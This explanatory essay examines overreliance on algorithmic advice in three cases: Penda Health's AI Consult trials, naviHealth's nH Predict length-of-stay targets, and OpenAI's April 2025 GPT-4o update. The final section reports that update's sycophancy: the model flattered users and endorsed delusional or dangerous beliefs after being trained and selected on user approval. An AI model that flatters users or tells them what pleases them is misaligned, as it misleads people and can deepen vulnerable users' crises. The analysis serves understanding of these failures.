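The best evidence on such a programme comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI language model to review their notes. At first they had to press a button to get advice, and many didn't. Between July and September 2024 they used the tool in 46.8% of consultations.

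For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of those consultations. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), most often about medication. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice in 67 of those cases (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. The paper puts the adoption rate for beneficial advice at only 22% and concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice.

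The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them does not show that pressing clinicians to follow the tool would be reckless. Reviewers had a safety concern about the clinician's original notes in 547 consultations, and in 118 of these (22%) the tool led the clinician to reduce the risk, which required changing something. Harmful advice was sometimes approval of a mistake already in the notes, so it could count as adopted even if the clinician changed nothing. A later audit of the cases flagged as major found that most involved omissions of this kind and that many were matters of judgement. The 58% therefore includes some errors that clinicians would have made anyway. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

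The same review found that clinicians failed to act on good advice more often than they followed bad advice. In 362 consultations, clinicians stuck with a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given them helpful guidance.

### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version, which runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the model checks it and returns a colour:

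- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can still leave the decision as it was.

Michigan Public (2026) describes how the tool helped Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, catch a sign of a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

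*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the new version across nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access. For the rest, the model produced warnings that nobody saw, so the researchers could compare the groups. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda's main adoption metric was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last verdict on any part of the record was red. It works like an override rate for the most serious warnings. At the start it was 35% to 40% in both groups, so having the tool made little difference. Penda reviewed the red warnings, found them generally sound and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and presented real cases in which a warning had improved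 care. Managers contacted individuals about their use of the tool, sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and rank among peers, and publicly recognised those who did well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

The campaign didn't work equally well for everyone. The tenth of clinicians who had most often acted on warnings went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, but among the worst performers the share of visits left in red rose again towards the end.

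The left-in-red rate falls whether a clinician clears a red warning by improving the patient's care, adding a missing detail to the notes, or following wrong advice. So Korom and colleagues also had 108 physicians review the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
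| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

During the campaign, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. In the first month, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. These results are good evidence that clinicians were not just clearing warnings to improve their rank, because outside physicians who knew nothing about the metric also saw fewer mistakes.

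The evidence that the coaching caused the improvement is weaker. During the first month, Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its warnings. The red pop-ups did not reliably appear early on, so some of the later gain must have come from clinicians seeing the warnings. A trial that coached only half of the clinicians with access could have separated these effects.

The reviewers also judged the visits from the notes alone. By the end, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for those without it, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. When language models graded the visits, the fall in treatment errors was larger than in the physicians' ratings, at 21.5% with GPT-4.1. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, since clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to meet a similar model's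 criteria. They also point out that the models agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

Red warnings contained useful information. The physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the treatment was left in red, but in only 33.6% of those left in green. For diagnosis the figures were 46.2% and 20.5%, while for tests error rates did not differ by colour. A left-in-red rate of zero would still be a bad target, because more than half of the diagnoses that clinicians left in red had no meaningful error.

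### What happened to the patients

The tool had no clear effect on how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. All 36 clinicians who answered the survey said the tool improved their care. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight.

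Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Among patients who received inappropriate medication, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they felt they had got the medicine they needed. A clinic that tried to minimise the share of patients who went elsewhere might well prescribe too many drugs.

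A second test ran from April to July 2025 and focused on patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. The trial counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

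Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without the tool, but the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and only 401 of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, or five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The margin of error for the odds ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so they could not conclude that the tool helped.

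The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which now looks unrealistic for a tool that checks notes. Expert reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of clinicians who had the tool. Either the improvement in care was too small to show up in two weeks, or some of the improvement was only in the notes. Clinicians in the control group may also have already learned from AI Consult, since Penda had been using versions of it for over a year.

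Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to follow the warnings, so it doesn't show whether patients would have done better under Penda's coaching campaign.

### Did clinicians follow wrong warnings?

Korom and colleagues relied on patient safety reports, which staff file when they notice actual or possible harm, and did not measure how often clinicians followed a wrong warning. Staff filed 12 reports in ten weeks, and the tool's advice had not created a new risk in any of them. In six, including two deaths, a warning might have prevented or reduced the harm, but the clinician had no access to it, didn't see it or didn't act on it. The reports offer some reassurance about dramatic accidents, but the reviewing physicians found errors in a large share of ordinary visits, so staff must have left nearly all errors unreported, including any that the tool caused.

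The fall in total errors is better evidence because the total includes any new errors caused by wrong warnings. These new errors must have been fewer than the errors the tool prevented. No type of mistake the physicians recorded was more common in the AI group.

The later trial did measure responses to wrong warnings. Its expert panel judged 1,000 red warnings and how the clinicians had responded to each. The counts that Agweyu and colleagues give for each combination add up as follows:

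| Experts' verdict on the warning | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Clinicians at least partly followed 78% of the good warnings and 60% of the bad ones. The gap is about as small as in the question-answering experiment described earlier. Because there were only 42 bad warnings, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 73%, and a clinician who partly followed a bad warning may have followed only the harmless part. Still, trained clinicians treating real patients did not reliably reject bad advice.

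Clinicians failed to fully follow good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, mainly because much more of the advice was good. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, and in 701 of these the clinician had followed the warning only partly or not at all.

These counts help explain why pushing clinicians to follow warnings could work at Penda. If clinicians had acted on every red warning they ignored, they would have followed 206 more good warnings and 17 more bad ones, or about 12 good ones for each bad one. In the Seoul emergency department, acting on every overridden alert would have meant following 15 relevant alerts and 340 irrelevant ones. The same push could therefore help patients at Penda and harm them in Seoul. The Penda ratio covers only red warnings, and one dangerous recommendation might outweigh several useful ones, so a clinic would also need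 to know how serious the errors are.

Penda checked the quality of its warnings before it pressed clinicians to follow them. It also let clinicians make the final decisions and had outsiders look for errors. A hospital that copied only Penda's ranking of clinicians would leave out these safeguards, which made the approach reasonably safe.

### Working without the tool

Even good advice could cause harm later if clinicians lose the ability to work without it. At Penda the opposite seemed to happen. The share of visits in which the model's first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. That is plausible, but the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the model would rate well, and they still had the tool when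 the researchers measured the change.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the video. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tools arrived with those performed without it in the three months after. In the later period, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used AI.

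The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had AI tools, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of about a fifth. If the AI caused it, the doctors may have come to depend on the tool to direct their attention.

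However, nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the decline. The centres were busier, with total examinations rising from 795 to 1,382 (including 734 with AI), and doctors with less time or more fatigue may find fewer growths. The patients may have differed too. These explanations are more credible because, even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Lost skill alone wouldn't easily explain this, because the tool was there to compensate. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, although a change in where they look could happen faster.

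Agweyu and colleagues cite the study when they warn that long reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills, and they call for research into which designs prevent it. Researchers could test for this erosion by randomly assigning some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then comparing both groups with the AI switched off. Override and adherence rates can't replace this test because they only measure what clinicians do while the tool is giving advice.

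## naviHealth: staff targets for matching an algorithm's prediction

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Hospitals count how often doctors override an alert, but naviHealth went further and gave its staff a numerical target for keeping to an algorithm's forecast.

naviHealth's clients are insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. After a stroke or a broken hip, many of these people need rehabilitation in a nursing home. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of it. Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same basic care, but they receive a set payment per member, so they save money when a patient goes home sooner. naviHealth offered to manage the first 60 to 90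 days of care after a hospital stay in return for a share of the savings.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. A case manager answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet, and within minutes the tool estimates the length of stay and gives a discharge date. The company had published no study of the forecasts' accuracy.

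The tool estimates how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A forecast based on their records could correctly predict when patients usually leave but still be wrong about when they are ready to go.

Case managers ran the tool, collected the medical records, and either argued for more time or recommended ending payment. A naviHealth physician made the final decision.

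### From 3% to 1%

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers then began to treat the forecast as a date to hit instead of a guide. Internal documents show that in 2022, case managers had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the tool projected. In 2023, the target narrowed to less than 1%. It applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101.

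The two targets may not be directly comparable. The 2023 figure included "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document didn't mention them. When short stays count, a patient's relapse could help a case manager meet the target. If a patient with a 20-day forecast goes back to hospital after five days, the group's total falls by 15 days, which offsets longer stays by other patients.

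A naviHealth spokesperson discussed the 1% target with STAT, so its existence is well established. The spokesperson said it was one of several performance measures and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. The company denied applying it to any individual patient's care.

The consequences for staff are less certain. Former case managers said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possible dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case doesn't show that staff could be fired for missing the target alone.

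Managers also discouraged exceptions through a training document. If a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, case managers were supposed to reply, in part, that the forecast already reflected similar patients, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. That is a reasonable purpose, but under the target, a case manager who accepted the evidence could get a worse performance score.

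### How much room a 1% target leaves

For one patient with a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If a case manager sees that the patient needs 24 days, allowing that stay would far exceed the limit. But the real target covered a group of patients, so shorter stays for others could in principle offset the four extra days.

Suppose a case manager has ten patients, each with a 20-day forecast. The forecasts total 200 days, and the limit is 202. If one patient stays 24 days and the others leave as forecast, the total is 204. To meet the target, the case manager must cut that patient's stay by two days or discharge others early. Under the 3% target, the limit would have been 206, which allows one 24-day stay but not two.

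A narrow limit causes trouble even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose that patients' real needs vary around a 20-day forecast with a standard deviation of 8 days, and that every patient stays exactly as long as necessary. For n patients, the total then varies by chance with a standard deviation of:

8 × √n days

With 400 patients in a year, the forecast total is 8,000 days and the standard deviation is 160 days. The 1% target allows 80 extra days, so a case manager who made no mistakes would still miss it about 31% of the time.

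| Patients | Chance of missing a 3% target | Chance of missing a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (about a month) | 33% | 44% |
| 400 (about a year) | 7% | 31% |

The 8-day figure is an assumption, and more varied patients would raise the chance of missing the target. naviHealth broke its results down by month, and in the group of case managers that STAT saw, the figures met the target early in 2023 but rose above it in the summer. Someone who wanted to be sure of meeting the target would have to follow the forecasts closely or shorten some stays.

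### Following a forecast without trusting it

In most of the earlier cases, overreliance was a possible side effect of pursuing some other number. A programmer who accepts a bug from Copilot, for example, has usually failed to notice it. At naviHealth, the target was agreement with the algorithm. Whenever the forecasts for a group of patients were too short overall, case managers had to overrely on the algorithm to meet the target, accepting forecasts they should have rejected even if they noticed the errors.

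The case managers who spoke to STAT often thought a forecast was wrong, so automation bias doesn't explain why they would follow it. Employees with a query quota could harmlessly inflate their numbers by sending the same question five times, but the case managers had no such option because naviHealth's figure was based on days of real patients' care.

The target was also one-sided. In STAT's example, a group of patients with a forecast of 100 days would meet the target by staying 90. Case managers therefore had more reason to follow forecasts that were too short than ones that were too long.

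Following a bad forecast closely can make it look accurate. If a patient needs 24 days but leaves on day 17 because payment stops, a 17-day forecast appears exactly right. If that stay enters the database, it will make later forecasts shorter. naviHealth has not disclosed enough about its data to show whether this happened.

There were good reasons to use a forecast. For decades, nursing homes had kept some patients longer than necessary because each extra day brought in money. Most people would rather be at home, where they also have a lower risk of infection. Several former employees found the tool helpful and objected only to how managers applied it. Some research from before the targets found that Medicare Advantage patients used less rehabilitation than those in traditional Medicare and did equally well or better. A shorter stay isn't necessarily worse, but the target gave case managers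 the same incentive to match the prediction whether or not a patient was ready to leave.

### What happened to patients

Two of STAT's cases ended with a judge ruling against the insurer. nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The tool predicted a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying a few days after the 15 days had passed, and she went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000. A judge ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full.

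These rulings establish that two denials were wrong and came soon after the forecast date. But the denials were made in 2019 and 2020, before the documented targets, so they can't show what effect the targets had. They suggest that the forecasts could affect payment even without the targets.

In 2021, naviHealth employees complained to one another that the company's physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, against the staff's recommendations. A supervisor conceded that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read all the documents in a case.

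The complaints are relevant to UnitedHealth's main defence, that nH Predict only guides care and medical directors decide whether to deny coverage based on Medicare's criteria. Medical directors could be the ones who sign the denials, and the algorithm could still have a large influence on the result. Case managers decided whether to ask for more time, and a physician who read little of the file would depend heavily on their recommendation. But a physician who overruled staff without reading their notes may have been rushed or strict rather than following the forecast.

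### Reversed denials and rare appeals

The best-known figure about nH Predict, a 90% error rate, comes from a lawsuit. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the families of two patients who had died, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, accuse UnitedHealth of knowingly using a model with that error rate. They base the figure on their claim that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They state this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but has not yet proved.

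The reversal rate covers only the denials that patients challenged, so even if it is correct, it isn't an error rate for the tool. The plaintiffs say that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they took this figure from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives a more relevant figure. In 2022, patients in Medicare Advantage challenged fewer than 10% of denied requests for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for care.

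Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and 90 of those appeals succeed. If every appeal decision is correct, at least 90 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. Any number of the 900 denials that patients didn't appeal could also have been wrong, so the error rate lies anywhere between 9% and 99%. It is probably well below 90%, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

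Government inspectors avoided this problem by reviewing a sample of denials whether or not anyone had appealed. The subcommittee cites their finding that 13% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 met Medicare's rules. This kind of evidence is much better, but the finding covers the whole industry and requests made before treatment, while the lawsuit concerns naviHealth's decisions to end stays.

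A former case manager told Ross and Herman that when a patient won an appeal, her supervisor had her request new medical records immediately, and another denial nearly always followed, often within days. naviHealth said a second denial could have a legitimate reason, such as a new wheelchair ramp that allowed the patient to go home. Lynch said her supervisor also told her that too many of her patients were appealing. Successful appeals lengthened stays, so they presumably made the target harder to meet.

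### What the Senate investigation found

The subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare and two other large insurers. UnitedHealthcare had become much more likely to deny rehabilitation and other care after a hospital stay, though its overall denial rate barely changed.

| Prior authorisation requests to UnitedHealthcare | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
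| Admission to a skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All care in facilities after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

UnitedHealthcare began moving this work to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year of the arrangement. The denial rate for post-hospital care stayed fairly stable at CVS, another insurer, which makes an industry-wide cause less likely.

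The figures show that denials rose, but they are only indirect evidence about the staff targets. They cover refusals to admit patients, whereas the targets concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other automated tools at the time, and it told the subcommittee that nH Predict didn't make decisions about admissions. The subcommittee's staff relied on press reports for information about the targets, so their report doesn't independently confirm STAT's account.

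Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end payment on the prediction alone. The subcommittee wanted regulators to go further by having insurers adopt rules that keep predictive tools from influencing human reviewers. The concern is sensible because an insurer could have a physician examine every case and still reward the staff who prepare those cases if their decisions match the forecast.

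### The lawsuit in 2026

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit". The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs proceed with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with patients and its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The plaintiffs must show that UnitedHealth broke that promise by using nH Predict.

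They also allege that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts, but they rely largely on STAT's reporting for this claim. Better evidence may come from the company's own files. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose nH Predict's source code or data. The order leaves open whether the company used the tool to decide coverage, which the parties can argue later.

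In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for class certification, the stage at which a judge decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August, the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026). As of these filings, the central allegations were unproven.

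The staff records could provide a more direct test of the target's effect than anything published so far. If case managers became less likely to request more time for patients with similar medical needs when the limit fell from 3% to 1%, that would be strong evidence that the target changed their recommendations.

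## The April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Managers at naviHealth had used a metric to influence their staff, whereas OpenAI used metrics to shape the product itself. The company trained the model partly on users' approval, then chose between versions partly by how much test users liked them and how often they came back.

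OpenAI published its own post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

### From training to rollback

OpenAI starts each update with a base model that has already learned to produce text, and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

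For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them on some of its users in A/B tests. In these tests, OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version called HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

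Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that when OpenAI began tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the company.

Before a launch, experienced staff also talk to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up an internal messaging channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The post-mortem describes the concern more vaguely, with some testers finding the model slightly off and some more worried about its tone and style.

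OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although the Model Spec discourages sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few colleagues' impressions. According to the post-mortem, they released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

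| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released GG, the version before HH |
| 24–25 April | Released HH to all users |
| 27 April | Concluded that HH was behaving badly, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published the longer post-mortem |

Users had started complaining right away. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more dangerous replies that users reported. In one, ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

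### Training: more weight on approval

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

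A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, then:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
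| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once the weight on approval passes one third, so a modest change in the weights across that point can switch training from favouring frankness to favouring flattery. This may help explain why OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update and got an obvious one, though OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

It is also uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams attributed it to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI is more cautious in its post-mortem, where it gives an "early assessment" that several changes contributed in combination and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update launched with a system message (standing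 instructions that the model receives before the conversation) that had unintended effects. Training HH again without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models would be the clearest test, but OpenAI has not reported doing so.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published before the post-mortem, describes thumbs ratings as one of the signals from which its models normally learn.

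OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on a larger source of approval data, users' choices between two answers. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), links GPT-4o's sycophancy to an internal shift from professional evaluations towards user feedback. In passages that the blogger ziyunli excerpts from the report, people involved in the training describe a method called local user preference optimization, in which ChatGPT showed users two answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred.

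Early versions trained heavily in this way did not do much better on OpenAI's internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the finished model very much. People may reasonably prefer clearer or friendlier answers even if they are no more intelligent, so this does not prove that the model flattered users. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. The April update therefore probably increased an existing dependence on user approval.

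### Selection: good numbers against expert doubts

OpenAI could have rejected the sycophantic model after the A/B test, but it took the results as a reason to release it. In its post-mortem, OpenAI conceded that the tests lacked the right signals to measure sycophancy in enough detail.

It is puzzling that test users liked a model that so many people mocked a few days later. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, compared the model to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985. She guessed that users prefer the flattering answer when they compare two, but come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. This explains the side-by-side results well, but not why people came back to HH more often, since they must have used it more than once.

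The people who complained may also have differed from those who came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, and someone who enjoyed the praise had little reason to post about it. OpenAI has not published HH's return rate after the launch. The backlash therefore doesn't show that flattery would have lost the company users.

Averages can also hide rare but serious effects. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in an A/B test of 100,000. If flattery made those 70 worse but slightly pleased everyone else, the average rating would still go up. If it also led some of the 70 to use ChatGPT every day, their daily use would count as a success in the test.

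### How strongly an A/B test can shape a model

According to one argument, the danger lies almost entirely in training, because A/B tests provide too little information to shape a model much. A decision to release or reject an update carries at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no. Choosing the best of n versions carries at most log₂(n) bits, or about 2.3 bits for five versions. A user's choice between two answers also carries at most one bit, but OpenAI could train on millions of those choices every day.

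The argument is probably right about where HH's flattery came from, because an A/B test can only select among versions that engineers have already made. But the number of bits measures how many alternatives a decision rules out, not how much they differ. A one-bit decision can be between two almost identical models or between a frank one and a flattering one. Here, one decision put HH into a product with about 500 million weekly users.

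Statistics gives a better idea of the effect. Suppose the versions' A/B scores follow a bell curve. The more versions a company tests, the further the winner tends to be above the average:

| Versions tested | Information in the choice, at most | Winner's average lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 1.16 |
| 20 | 4.3 bits | 1.87 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 2.51 |

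If more sycophantic versions tend to score higher, choosing the winner also raises sycophancy, by an average of:

rise in sycophancy = r × lead × s

Here r is the correlation between A/B score and sycophancy, and s is the standard deviation of sycophancy across versions. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the rise is 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58 standard deviations. If the versions are all about equally sycophantic, s is small and choosing among them hardly changes sycophancy. The same A/B test raises sycophancy much more if training on approval has made some versions much more sycophantic than others, because s is then large. Training on approval can therefore increase the effect of selecting on approval, even though the test is no more informative than before.

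Small effects can also add up. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Five rounds of the example above would raise sycophancy by 2.9 standard deviations if each round starts from the previous round's winner and the versions vary as much each time. In practice, sycophancy would probably rise more slowly, because engineers work against it when they notice it.

No published figures show how much the A/B test favored sycophancy, because OpenAI has not released sycophancy scores for HH, GG or the versions that lost to HH. If the losing versions were just as sycophantic, the test merely failed to catch a fault they all shared. If they were much less sycophantic, it helped select the worst one. Either way, the test had a large influence on the launch, since OpenAI says it went ahead because of users' reactions. A test that provides little information is still a concern when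 a company lets its result overrule people who have noticed a problem.

### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in a post on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. If two updates in a row were too flattering, the thumbs reward added in April can't be the whole explanation. Gradual selection for flattery and the older training on users' choices could both have contributed.

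Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. A person who believes such a claim is overrelying on the model and is unlikely to give the response a thumbs-down.

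These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of the people might have become ill anyway. HH was available for less than a week, so it can't account for harms that developed over the spring and summer. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

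Whether OpenAI is legally responsible is still in dispute. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company's records on engagement, retention and sycophancy in June 2026. Eight states sued in October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for young users and continues to add safeguards.

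### Promises and new targets

In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the post-mortem, it made more specific commitments to add sycophancy tests to its release process, take hands-on testing more seriously and offer some versions to volunteers first. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good.

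Those commitments would have helped with HH, because a failed sycophancy test is harder to dismiss than a tester's impression. They were less specific about training. OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback but set no limit on the weight of user approval. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

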